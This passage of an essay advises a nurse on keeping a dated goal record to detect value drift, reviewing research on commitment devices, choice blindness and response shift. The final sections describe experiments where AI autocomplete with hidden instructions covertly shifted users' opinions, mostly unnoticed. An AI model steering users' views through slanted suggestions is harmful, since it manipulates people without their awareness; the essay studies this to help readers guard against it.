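People don't seem to expect enjoyment to matter this much. When Woolley and colleagues asked a separate group what would keep someone to a healthy-eating goal, the group leaned towards importance over enjoyment. In another survey, 90% said they would choose a resolution because it mattered in the long run. Left to herself, Lena might fill her January page with reasons why nursing is worthwhile and forget to mention whether she likes it. She should write down both, because one can change by October without the other. If she enjoys her shifts as much as ever but now thinks staying is a mistake, the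 change has come from something other than the shifts. It could be a conversation with her sister or a hundred evenings with the assistant, though the comparison can't show which.

### Persistence and noticing a change

The resolutions study is broadly more like the safeguard than the student trials are, since it has a dated statement in the person's own words and three return visits. But participants saw their old resolution before they answered, which could pull their answers towards it. They could describe their progress only as still pursuing the resolution, having quit or having achieved it. Someone who dropped a savings goal to pay for a parent's care would have to choose the same answer as someone who lost interest. Giving up a goal can be the right decision, particularly once it has become unattainable.

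The student trials also did not test whether a written record helps people notice that their goals have changed, so the gains at McGill and the null result in Toronto leave that question open. A student who wrote in September that she wanted to be an accountant, and realised in March that she had only been repeating her father's wishes, might have gained a great deal from having that record. If she then changed course and lost credits, she would count as a failure on the Rotterdam measure.

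These studies are more useful as a guide to what to write, although there is little evidence on which parts of the exercise matter. At McGill, students who wrote more about their ideal future improved more (a correlation of 0.30), but the number of plans, obstacles and benchmarks they listed did not predict improvement. In Rotterdam, students with fuller and more specific plans earned more credits. Conscientious students may both write more and study more, so neither pattern shows that a particular part of the exercise works. Rotterdam students whose goals were unrelated to study also earned as many credits as those with academic goals. This conflicts with the theory of Locke and Latham, who co-authored the paper and acknowledge the conflict.

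The better argument for including more than targets is that a target shows only that something changed. Suppose Lena writes the following in January:

- **Target:** Finish the palliative care course by September and stay on the ward for at least another two years.
- **Priority:** This comes before earning more, but after having two free evenings a week.
- **Reasons:** I like working out what a frightened patient needs, and I'm getting better at it. It also matters to me that somebody does this well.
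- **Obstacle:** Night shifts wear me out, and by spring I will probably want to leave.
- **Plan:** If I sleep badly for two weeks running, I will ask for a change of rota.

The plan begins with "if", like the three-month rule in her precommitment statement, but it applies when she is tired and still wants to stay, while the rule applies once she has decided to go. She can include the plan without restraining her later self.

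She should also keep the page private. The Rotterdam exercise ended with a photograph of each student next to a sentence beginning "I will", which the university published on its website and Facebook page. Schippers and colleagues chose this because making a goal public strengthens commitment. But it also makes a change of mind embarrassing, which is a disadvantage for a record meant as evidence. And it encourages slogans, such as their example "I will work as hard as possible to attain my goals". The Toronto researchers wanted students to write freely, so they promised to delete the writing after emailing each student a copy.

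In October the entry about obstacles may be the most useful. If Lena's main reason for leaving is exhaustion, she can see that she expected it and wanted to stay anyway. She can also check whether she ever asked for the change of rota. The nights may be worse than she expected, in which case she has learned something since January. But if they are about as bad as she predicted, tiredness alone doesn't explain why she now wants to leave, and she has a reason to ask what else has changed.

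## Savings accounts and gym contracts that bind the person who signs

The students and resolution-makers could drop their goals whenever they liked. Lena can do the same with the goals on her January page, unless she adds the rule about waiting three months and talking to her sister. Economists have tested stricter rules than hers, in which people lock up their own savings or agree to pay a penalty if they miss deposits. These experiments are relevant to what a precommitment statement should contain, though the goals concerned money, exercise and phone use, and none of the experiments involved an AI assistant.

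### Why people restrict themselves

People sometimes give up options even though they could keep them and choose not to use them. The usual explanation is *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In a common model, people count a reward at full value if they get it today and multiply every later reward by the same fraction, β (beta).

Suppose β is 0.55 and someone must choose between 200 pesos in six months and 300 pesos in seven. Both sums are in the future, so today they feel like 110 and 165, and the person prefers the 300. Six months later, the 200 pesos are available immediately and count in full, while the 300 are still a month away and count as 165, so the person takes the 200. They have learned nothing new in the meantime, so if they foresee the reversal, they have a reason to choose the 300 early and make that choice binding.

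The economist Thomas Schelling describes this as a contest between two selves. In *Choice and Consequence* (1984), he writes about smokers who want both clean lungs and a cigarette, and about the tricks people use to outwit themselves. But he does not assume that the earlier self is always right. In one of his cases, a woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she begs for it. If she begs, the doctor has two conflicting requests from the same patient, and it isn't obvious that the doctor should follow the first. Clinicians face a similar conflict with some psychiatric advance statements.

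In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people who know they will be weak can still act rationally, by arranging things beforehand so that the weakness does no harm. In his example, taken from Homer, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster thought constitutions could let a society bind itself in the same way. By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he doubted this, because people who write constitutions mostly bind others, including their opponents and later generations. He also paid more attention to cases where binding is impossible or unwise.

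Ulysses had an easy case for being tied to the mast because the song was short, he knew what it would do to him, and he wanted to get home both before and after he heard it. Lena's January rule is more like a constitution in that it would apply nine months later, when she may know things about the ward that she didn't know in January.

### A savings account that stays shut

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer a savings account that restricted withdrawals (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). Clients chose a date or a target amount and could not withdraw money until they reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one. Clients also recorded what they were saving for, most often a celebration such as Christmas, and kept a certificate with the goal on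 it. Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account.

A year later, people assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group. That was about 80% of what they had held at the start, and the average includes everyone who turned the account down. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

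A third group of clients is especially relevant to a goal record because they wrote down a goal but were not offered the restraint of the new account. The bank's marketers visited them, asked them to set a savings goal and had them write it on a certificate. Their savings grew by 124 pesos more than the control group's and 288 pesos less than those of the people offered the account, but neither difference was statistically significant.

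A few large savers can distort averages like these, so Ashraf and colleagues also counted how many people had increased their savings by more than a fifth. The share was 6.4 percentage points higher in the group offered the account than in the group with only a written goal, a statistically significant difference. The restricted account therefore probably had some effect beyond that of a written goal. Most clients also bought a locked box that only the bank could open, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the box, the restriction or the label on the money.

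There is weak evidence that the account attracted women with present bias. In a survey before the offer, about 27.5% of people were impatient when choosing between today and next month but more patient when the choice was six months away. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account, though this result was also borderline, and the difference among men was small. Another 19.8% of people were patient now and impatient later. Ashraf and colleagues think most of those answers were noise. If so, some of the answers that looked like present bias were probably noise too.

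The restriction stopped people from taking money out, but nothing made them put money in. Half the accounts received no deposit after the first, and only 6 of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount reached it within the year. Similarly, a rule against resigning could keep Lena on the ward, but it wouldn't help keep her interested in her patients.

### Buyers who default

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested an account with a penalty for failing to save, also in the Philippines. Everyone in the study was offered a free ordinary account and help with a savings plan. Half were also offered an account that committed them to regular deposits, usually weekly. Those who opened one chose their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on the goal, roughly a day's wage. The bank would give the penalty to charity if they fell three deposits behind.

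People offered the account had saved, on average, 429 pesos more than the control group by the date they had set for their goal, typically after four or five months. A quarter of the participants had instead been offered an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues designed, and they had saved 148 pesos more than the control group.

But the average combined very different outcomes. Of the 114 people who opened the penalty account, 51 completed their plan and 63 (55%) defaulted. Of those 63, 35 never made a second deposit, and 31 lost everything they had put in. When the bank offered a second round, 71% of the defaulters declined it, as did 35% of those who had succeeded. Some of those who had succeeded may have had nothing more to save for.

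Emergencies such as illness or lost work explain only some of the defaults. In a later survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 3% a week, whereas about 31% of account holders stopped right after the opening deposit. If emergencies were the main cause, defaults should also have been spread more evenly over the months.

John suggests that many people chose a penalty too small to work, since 80% picked the lowest one allowed. A simplified version of the paper's model shows how this can happen. Suppose depositing 100 pesos brings a benefit worth 110 later. A person with a β of 0.55 values that benefit at 60.5 when the deposit is due, so they will make it only if the penalty for skipping it is at least 39.5. If they believe their β is 0.84, they expect to value the benefit at 92.4 and think a penalty of 7.6 will be enough. They sign up for a penalty of 10, fail to save and lose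 the 10, which leaves them worse off than if they had never signed.

People who were present-biased but reported little temptation were more likely to open the account and then default, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Among people who opened the account, those with less say over household spending also defaulted more often, perhaps because setting money aside each week caused arguments they hadn't foreseen. Such arguments would be a problem for a precommitment statement too, because Lena can promise to stay on the ward without the agreement of a partner who has to organise childcare around her night shifts.

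The marketers waited a week after people signed before collecting the opening deposit. Of the 159 people who had agreed to bind themselves with the penalty account, 45 (more than a quarter) then failed to pay the deposit. Some may have been short of money, and the study doesn't show how they would have fared with the account.

### Contracts for more exercise and for less

Even a person who honours a contract may have signed it for a poor reason. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would get only if they went at least 8 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never leave them with more money, so its only attraction was the pressure to exercise. Yet 64% chose it, as did 49% when the threshold was 12 visits and 32% when it was 16.

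The researchers then offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the person went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, and nobody can sensibly want both as a defence against their own weakness.

Carrera and colleagues ruled out the simplest kind of confusion, mistaking one contract for the other. They think people misjudge what such contracts are worth and tend to accept novel offers. Social pressure may also lead some people to accept contracts in experiments like these. But a wish to please the researchers doesn't easily explain why people accepted both contracts, because it is hard to see why the researchers would want them to exercise both more and less.

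People randomly given the conditional payment for 12 visits made about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks. But the team estimated that those who chose the contracts for more visits lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, even after counting the long-term benefits of exercise. This estimate depends on a model of what people really want. The same model gives an average β of 0.55, while people behaved as if they believed theirs was 0.84. The examples above use these two values.

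Before making these choices, some participants saw how often they had been to the gym and learned that members tend to overestimate their future visits. This made them less likely to sign a contract to visit more. Some people seem to have signed because they were too confident of making the required number of visits, although better self-knowledge might have been expected to increase demand for restraint.

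Lena could use both findings before she adopts a rule. She could recall how often she has kept similar promises, and she could write down the opposite rule, one that makes it harder to stay on the ward. If both rules sound equally sensible, she probably likes the idea of having a rule, and she can learn little about her goals from the one she thought of first.

### Limits on phone use

The savings contracts are mostly *hard* commitment devices, which remove an option or impose a material loss. A *soft* device leaves the option open but makes it slower or more uncomfortable to choose. The locked boxes in the first Philippine study were closer to soft devices, since their owners could easily break them open.

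For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave American smartphone users a tool for setting their own daily time limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. The limits were fairly soft, since some users could override one after a short wait. Access to the tool reduced use of the targeted apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, although nobody paid participants to set limits. *Digital Addiction* also reports that participants, like the gym members, were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

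A soft commitment device, which the user can override, suits phone use because the temptation is familiar and comes back every day. Someone who scrolls past midnight usually wanted to sleep beforehand and later wishes they had. If they have a good reason to stay online one evening, they can easily override the limit.

### What a precommitment statement should restrain

Lena's situation might involve present bias. After a bad night shift, the relief of leaving feels close, while the satisfaction of becoming a better nurse is years away. To check, she could adapt the questions in the Philippine survey and ask herself whether she wants to leave this month, and whether she would want to leave if the earliest possible date were a year away. If she would leave now but not in a year, she may be reacting to tiredness, and a short delay makes sense. If she wants to leave on either date, present bias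 is an unlikely explanation. This check can't separate growth from drift, because a person who has come to see herself as underpaid would also give the same answer to both questions.

Penalties are harder to justify when a person may have good reason to change the goal. In John's model, anyone who abandons the plan pays the penalty, including people who have good reasons to stop saving. In the earlier example, saving brings a net gain of 10, judged in advance, and a penalty of 40 is large enough to work. If there is a 20% chance that the person will have a good reason to drop the plan, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the contract is worth nothing. Any higher chance leaves the person worse off on average. Someone saving for a school fee due in June can be fairly sure that the chance is below 20%, but it is much harder for a nurse to be that sure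 about where she will want to work nine months later.

Lena could put several kinds of restraint in her statement, and their costs are very different in the two histories.

| What she writes in January | If the ward has got worse and she has learned from it | If the assistant has kept her attention on pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Reminder:** "Before I resign, I will reread this page." | She loses a few minutes. | She sees that patients used to come first, and can ignore it. |
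| **Waiting period:** "I will wait two weeks before giving notice." | She works two more weeks and might miss a vacancy. | A passing wish may fade, but the influence may continue. |
| **Named person:** "I will tell my sister first." | She has to explain herself, perhaps to someone who disapproves. | Her sister may notice that she talks about her work differently. |
| **Financial penalty:** "If I leave within a year, I will give €500 to charity." | She pays €500 for a sound decision. | She pays €500, which a higher salary soon covers. |

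The financial penalty is the worst of these for her purpose. In the first history, she might move to community nursing for the same pay and feel the full €500. In the second, the case she meant to guard against, she is leaving for a higher salary, which would make the penalty easier to ignore. Raising it to €5,000 might stop her from leaving in the second history, but it would also trap her in the first.

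A reminder, by contrast, imposes very little burden and, judging by the messages sent to the Toronto students, has little effect. But it only has to get Lena to look at her January page before she acts.

A waiting period has more force, but its value depends on what happens during it. A smoker's craving may pass with time, but if Lena spends the two weeks talking to the assistant about salaries every evening, the delay only gives it more time to influence her. She would do better to discuss the decision with people instead of the assistant during the wait. None of these studies supports her original three months over two weeks, and the shorter wait delays her less if she turns out to be right. In January, she should also wait a week before adopting a new rule, since so many of John's savers dropped out within a week of signing.

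Telling a named person adds some social pressure. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Borrow Less Tomorrow*, an American programme for paying off debt faster, used monthly reminders and then added peer support to give the commitment "teeth". For Lena, her sister's questions matter more than the pressure, because her sister has known her for years and has not taken part in the evening conversations. But her sister may have her own interests, such as wanting Lena to stay in the same town, so the rule should require a conversation with her but give her no veto.

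A reasonable statement would combine the reminder, the short wait and the conversation, and leave out the penalty. Lena should also be able to change the statement without paying anything, just as researchers can amend a registered study plan if they show what they changed and why.

If Lena wants something stricter, she would do better to limit her use of the assistant than her career choices. For example, she could decide that after a night shift she won't discuss with it whether to leave her job. This is much closer to the phone limits, because she knows when she will be tempted and will probably still agree with the limit the next morning. GPAI Policy Lab's ban on asking an AI for value judgments similarly restricts how its staff use the tool, without fixing what they should value. If Lena's limit turns out to be a mistake, she loses some convenient conversations but can still leave the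 ward.

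## Questionnaires altered without the respondent's knowledge

Lena would have no reason to reread the January page before resigning if she could remember what she had wanted. She probably thinks she could, because staying in nursing is a big question and she gave it some thought. Some psychologists have tested this kind of confidence by asking people to recall opinions they had given earlier. Others have secretly changed people's written answers to see whether they noticed.

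### A clipboard with a false page

The second method borrows from stage magic. Researchers use it to study *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that a supposed choice is not the one you made. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried it on 160 people they met walking through a park in Sweden:

1. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the group rated general principles. The rest rated current issues, such as whether governments ought to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.
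2. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which hid a reversed version underneath. Where the slip had "forbidden", for example, the page below had "permitted".
3. When the person folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. The ratings were now next to the reversed statements.
4. The experimenter asked the person to turn back, read three statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three were reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also restated the position, as in "so you do agree that...".
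5. At the end, the experimenter asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and then revealed the trick.

People noticed about 41% of the reversals on the spot, and usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. A few more claimed afterwards to have felt something was wrong, which brings the total to just under half. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal.

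Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. They agreed unanimously that 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The analysis left out neutral ratings, so these participants had started with an opinion. Undetected reversals moved ratings by an average of 4.4 points, roughly from a 7 to a 3.

The participants had filled in the page themselves a few minutes earlier, but when it conflicted with what they had meant, many believed what was written on it.

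### One week later

Hall and colleagues told people the truth straight away, so they could not see whether the reversed views would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people used a tablet to rate political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to give reasons for it. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

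People accepted about half of the alterations. The table shows the share of later answers that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer. The smaller experiment is listed first.

| What happened to the first answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered but corrected | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

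The top row exaggerates the effect of the trick, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less sure of. The researchers chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with the unaltered ones. A week later, the altered answers had moved about 5 points further than the unaltered ones in the first experiment and 7 points further in the second. The shift was modest, but it came from a single brief exchange in which the experimenter never argued for the altered answer.

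Giving reasons seems to have strengthened the effect. A week later, accepted alterations had shifted people's views by about 10 points if they had only confirmed the answer and about 20 if they had explained it. The people who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more alterations, so the accepted answers in the two groups are not strictly comparable. Across all altered answers, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

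This is a good argument for the order of steps in the safeguard, which has Lena write her October answers before she opens the January page. If she opened the page first and explained to herself why she had written it, she might convince herself of whatever was on it, true or false, and that could influence her answers.

An assistant with a memory could have a similar effect without any trickery. Suppose it stored a single grumpy remark of hers as "considering better-paid work" and asks her in June why pay has become so important to her. If she answers the question without disputing its premise, she is doing much the same thing as the people who explained an altered rating. No experiment described here tested this, but if she has her own record, she can easily check whether the premise is true.

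### Noticing and keeping quiet

Some people who seem not to notice the change may notice it but be too polite to say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which 64 people chose between pairs of pictures on a computer. In eight trials, the computer then showed the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps. After learning about the trick, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and they rarely mistook a picture they had really chosen for a swap. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

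Participants' pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they objected. In the second experiment, which used black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not objected to. They may have missed more of the swaps or forgotten the faces.

Social pressure seems to matter too. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Hall and colleagues had tried to make objecting easy by telling people that nobody would judge or dispute their opinions, and they thought people's surprise at the end was genuine. Their closing questions also let people admit suspicions they had not voiced. But they counted anyone who still said nothing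 as not having noticed, so their figure for unnoticed reversals could be somewhat too high.

Silence out of politeness doesn't easily explain why respondents' views were still different a week later, on a new form that mixed old statements with new ones. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggests that such shifts happen because people change their minds when they see the false answer, and because their memory fades. This is partly reassuring for Lena, who will read her page alone and so have no experimenter to humour by keeping a suspicion to herself. But she will read it months after writing it, when she will remember much less to check it against.

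Other studies differ on how far the effect extends. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered replies on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible to false feedback about their answers. But an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered replies, even when they had not detected the alteration. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, swapped pictures of faces. Preferences shifted immediately but, according to Strandberg and colleagues,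 had shifted back a week later.

### Whether strong views are safer

People are better at noticing changes to views they hold strongly. In the park, participants were more likely to notice a reversal if their rating had been extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Part of this advantage may come from the size of the change, because reversing an extreme rating moves it further and makes the change easier to spot. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no more likely to notice reversals than anyone else. In the larger of the two week-long experiments, people had given an average confidence of 77 out of 100 to the answers they later corrected and 58 to those they left uncorrected.

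People may be more likely to notice altered answers when the subject matters to them personally, but the evidence is mixed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which people detected nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that personal relevance made no difference in those age groups.

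Lena would therefore probably notice if someone reversed "I want to stay on the ward". She would be less likely to notice if someone moved pay from fifth to second in her list of reasons, although that might matter more in October. Writing in full sentences should give her some protection. In the park study, changing one word to its opposite was enough to reverse an answer, because participants had written only a number. If they had also written their reasons beforehand, a forger would have had to change those too or leave them contradicting the rating. None of these studies tested that kind of record, so the page still needs to be stored where nobody can alter it unnoticed.

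### Remembering an earlier opinion

Without a page, Lena would have to rely on memory, which can go wrong even if nobody interferes with her answers. In 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether busing children to other schools would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later, they tried to change the students' views on busing, then asked them what they had originally thought. The blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes* recounts that students can end up convinced they always held their new attitude. *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) likewise notes that people tend to recall their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones.

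In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross offered an explanation that also covers errors in the opposite direction. As Vanier, Oort and colleagues summarise it in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (2021), people first assess what they are like now, then apply a theory about whether they are likely to have changed. People who assume they have stayed the same will remember an earlier self much like the present one, while those who expect to have improved at a skill but haven't will remember having been worse at it than they were.

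Suppose Lena has forgotten that she rated staying on the ward 6 in January, and she now rates it 3. If she thinks of herself as a steady person who has never been entirely happy there, she might guess that she wrote 4, which would hide most of the drift. If she thinks the past year made her see the job more clearly, she might guess 7, which would exaggerate the drift, and remember being more naively devoted than she was. Either guess would feel like a memory, so she cannot tell by introspection which mistake she is making.

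If the page is genuine, it corrects either mistake, but a false page could make matters worse by replacing what she still remembers. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers then altered some of the answers. In a later memory test, people repeated 68% of the alterations they had accepted. The questions were about facts in the film, so these people were wrong about what they had seen, rather than just reconsidering an opinion.

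At her October review, before opening the old page, Lena can write down the rating she thinks she gave in January. She can then compare it with the rating on the page to see how much her memory has changed.

### The same number with a different meaning

Even a genuine record can mislead if the person's standards have changed. Health researchers call this *response shift*. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The person then has renal colic and learns that pain can be far worse than they had imagined. Their back hurts as much as before, but they now rate it 3.

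This type of response shift is called *recalibration*, a change in what the points on the scale mean. In *reprioritization*, some parts of a broad idea become more or less important to the person, as when someone disabled by a car crash comes to value friendships more than physical ability. In *reconceptualization*, the idea itself changes. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes how psychiatric patients may redefine a concept such as "depression" during treatment.

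The term comes from education research. In 1979, Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The researchers suspected that the programme had changed what people counted as dogmatic. They proposed a *then-test*, in which people rate their earlier state again after the programme, using their new standards.

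In a dialogue in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a patient named Bill rates his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards, an apparent improvement of three points. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6, so by his present standard he has improved by only one point. This kind of retrospective rating, called a then-test, depends on memory. Bill may have a better sense of scale now, or he may have forgotten how much it hurt. According to Vanier and colleagues, the kind of reconstruction Ross described is a rival explanation that researchers need to rule out.

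Recalibration could spoil one of Lena's most useful checks, whether her night shifts are worse than she expected. Suppose she rates her tiredness after nights as 6 out of 7 in January. In April she works ten nights in a fortnight. By October she is as tired as she was in January, but compared with April it feels like a 4. From the two ratings, she would conclude that the nights had become easier.

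### Saying what a 6 means

The remedy is to describe the points on the scale when first using it. Vanier and colleagues note that questions calling for personal judgment, such as how difficult it is to climb a flight of stairs, are particularly prone to response shift. That suggests tying the numbers to things a person can observe, although there seems to be no trial of whether such descriptions keep ratings comparable over months. For "staying in ward nursing", Lena might write:

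- **7:** I never look at job adverts, and I would turn down an offer from the clinic across town.
- **5:** I would consider an offer, but I'm not looking for one.
- **3:** I read job adverts most weeks.
- **1:** I would leave without another job to go to.

A 6 for tiredness could mean falling asleep before dinner on most days after a night shift. If that is still true in October, the answer is still 6, no matter how bad April was.

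Descriptions like these can also mislead, because behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to the goal. Lena may be reading adverts only because the assistant keeps finding them for her. She still needs to write her reasons in full sentences, including those that are hard to observe, such as liking the work with frightened patients. If a description goes out of date, say because the clinic closes, she can add a new, dated one and leave the old one in place.

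Reprioritization is a nuisance to a researcher who wants to know whether a treatment worked, but Lena should not try to eliminate it, because her record is meant to reveal changes in what matters most to her. In the toy calculation at the start, her overall rating fell from 6 to 3 although she had not changed her opinion of any feature of her job. To see such a change, she has to rate patients, colleagues, skill, hours and pay separately and rank them by importance.

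The descriptions of what each rating means belong on a separate sheet from the January ratings, so that in October she can see what a 6 means while she answers without seeing the ratings she gave before.

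## Biased autocomplete and the first statement of a view

In the choice blindness experiments, people gave their own answers and the researchers altered them afterwards. An AI writing tool can influence an answer earlier, while the person is still working out what to say, in which case no unaltered version exists. Many email and word-processing programs now have AI *autocomplete*, which suggests the next few words or sentences as someone types. If Lena writes her January page in one of these programs, an AI may help write the record she should make before she starts using an AI assistant.

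### Two experiments with slanted suggestions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested biased autocomplete in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. For half of these people, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

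Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, took the method to five other issues, with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education:

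- One group wrote alone.
- Another group saw suggestions of about 24 words from the model GPT-3.5 and could accept them by pressing the tab key. The researchers had set the model to favour standardised tests.
- A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before starting to write.

Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". People who had seen suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone.

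In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers gave GPT-4's suggestions a liberal slant on some topics and a conservative slant on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

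This time the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Those who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not, on average, change their answers.

Few people noticed the bias. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan adds that most denied the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 30% of people noticed the slant when it opposed their own view, and 10% did when it matched.

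The second experiment works much like the safeguard, because it compares a later answer with one given before the assistant was involved. That comparison revealed a shift that most people would have denied. But giving the earlier answer did not prevent the shift, so Lena can't count on writing her page to protect her from influence. The researchers could attribute the shift to the assistant because the views of people who wrote alone did not change. Lena has no such comparison group, so she can't know how her goals would have changed over the same months without an assistant.

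The 2023 experiment suggests that memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the discussion, because people who stated their views beforehand might have stuck to them. The assistant had shifted these remembered views too, by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for current opinions. If the two figures are comparable, anyone who checked their current view against their remembered one would have missed about two-thirds of the influence.

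### Reading an argument and writing with it

The assistant may simply have told people something they didn't know. To test this, the first experiment included a group that read the arguments as a list. If the arguments alone changed people's minds, the list should have worked about as well as the suggestions. The suggestions had a stronger effect, so something about writing with them must matter too.

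The comparison leaves some room for doubt about what that is. People read the list once, before they started, whereas suggestions kept appearing in the middle of their sentences. Some of the difference could therefore come from timing and repetition. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and mentioned three candidates:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** People feel uncomfortable about a gap between what they wrote and what they think, and close it by adjusting their opinion.
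- **Self-perception:** People work out what they think partly by looking at what they have written.
- **Biased scanning:** The arguments on one side come to mind more easily because people have just been dealing with them.

The first two resemble what happened when people explained an altered questionnaire answer and later moved towards it. The third resembles the toy calculation in which Lena's rating fell because she was thinking about pay.

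About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their opinions also shifted. This is weaker evidence than the main result because people who chose to ignore the suggestions may have differed from the control group to begin with. Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" them, which could simply mean that the average counts them.

Still, a rejected suggestion could plausibly have an effect. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote with a slanted assistant, then watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. Many had stopped asking themselves what they thought and started asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Others rejected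 a suggestion and then wrote a reply to it. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, but they had not chosen which ideas to consider.

The team also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would then appear in about 50%. When the team counted only words people typed themselves, the multiplier was 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

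These figures may overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had already written, so someone who brought up loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. But the researchers assigned people to the favourable or critical assistant at random, so reverse causation can't explain why the two groups' essays drifted towards different topics.

Lena could therefore reject every suggestion and still end up with a different page. Suppose she types "What I want from my work is" and the program offers "fair pay and regular hours". She deletes it and writes a paragraph about why money isn't her main concern. Every word is hers and she means it, but her January page would not have included that paragraph without the suggestion.

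### Why warnings did not help

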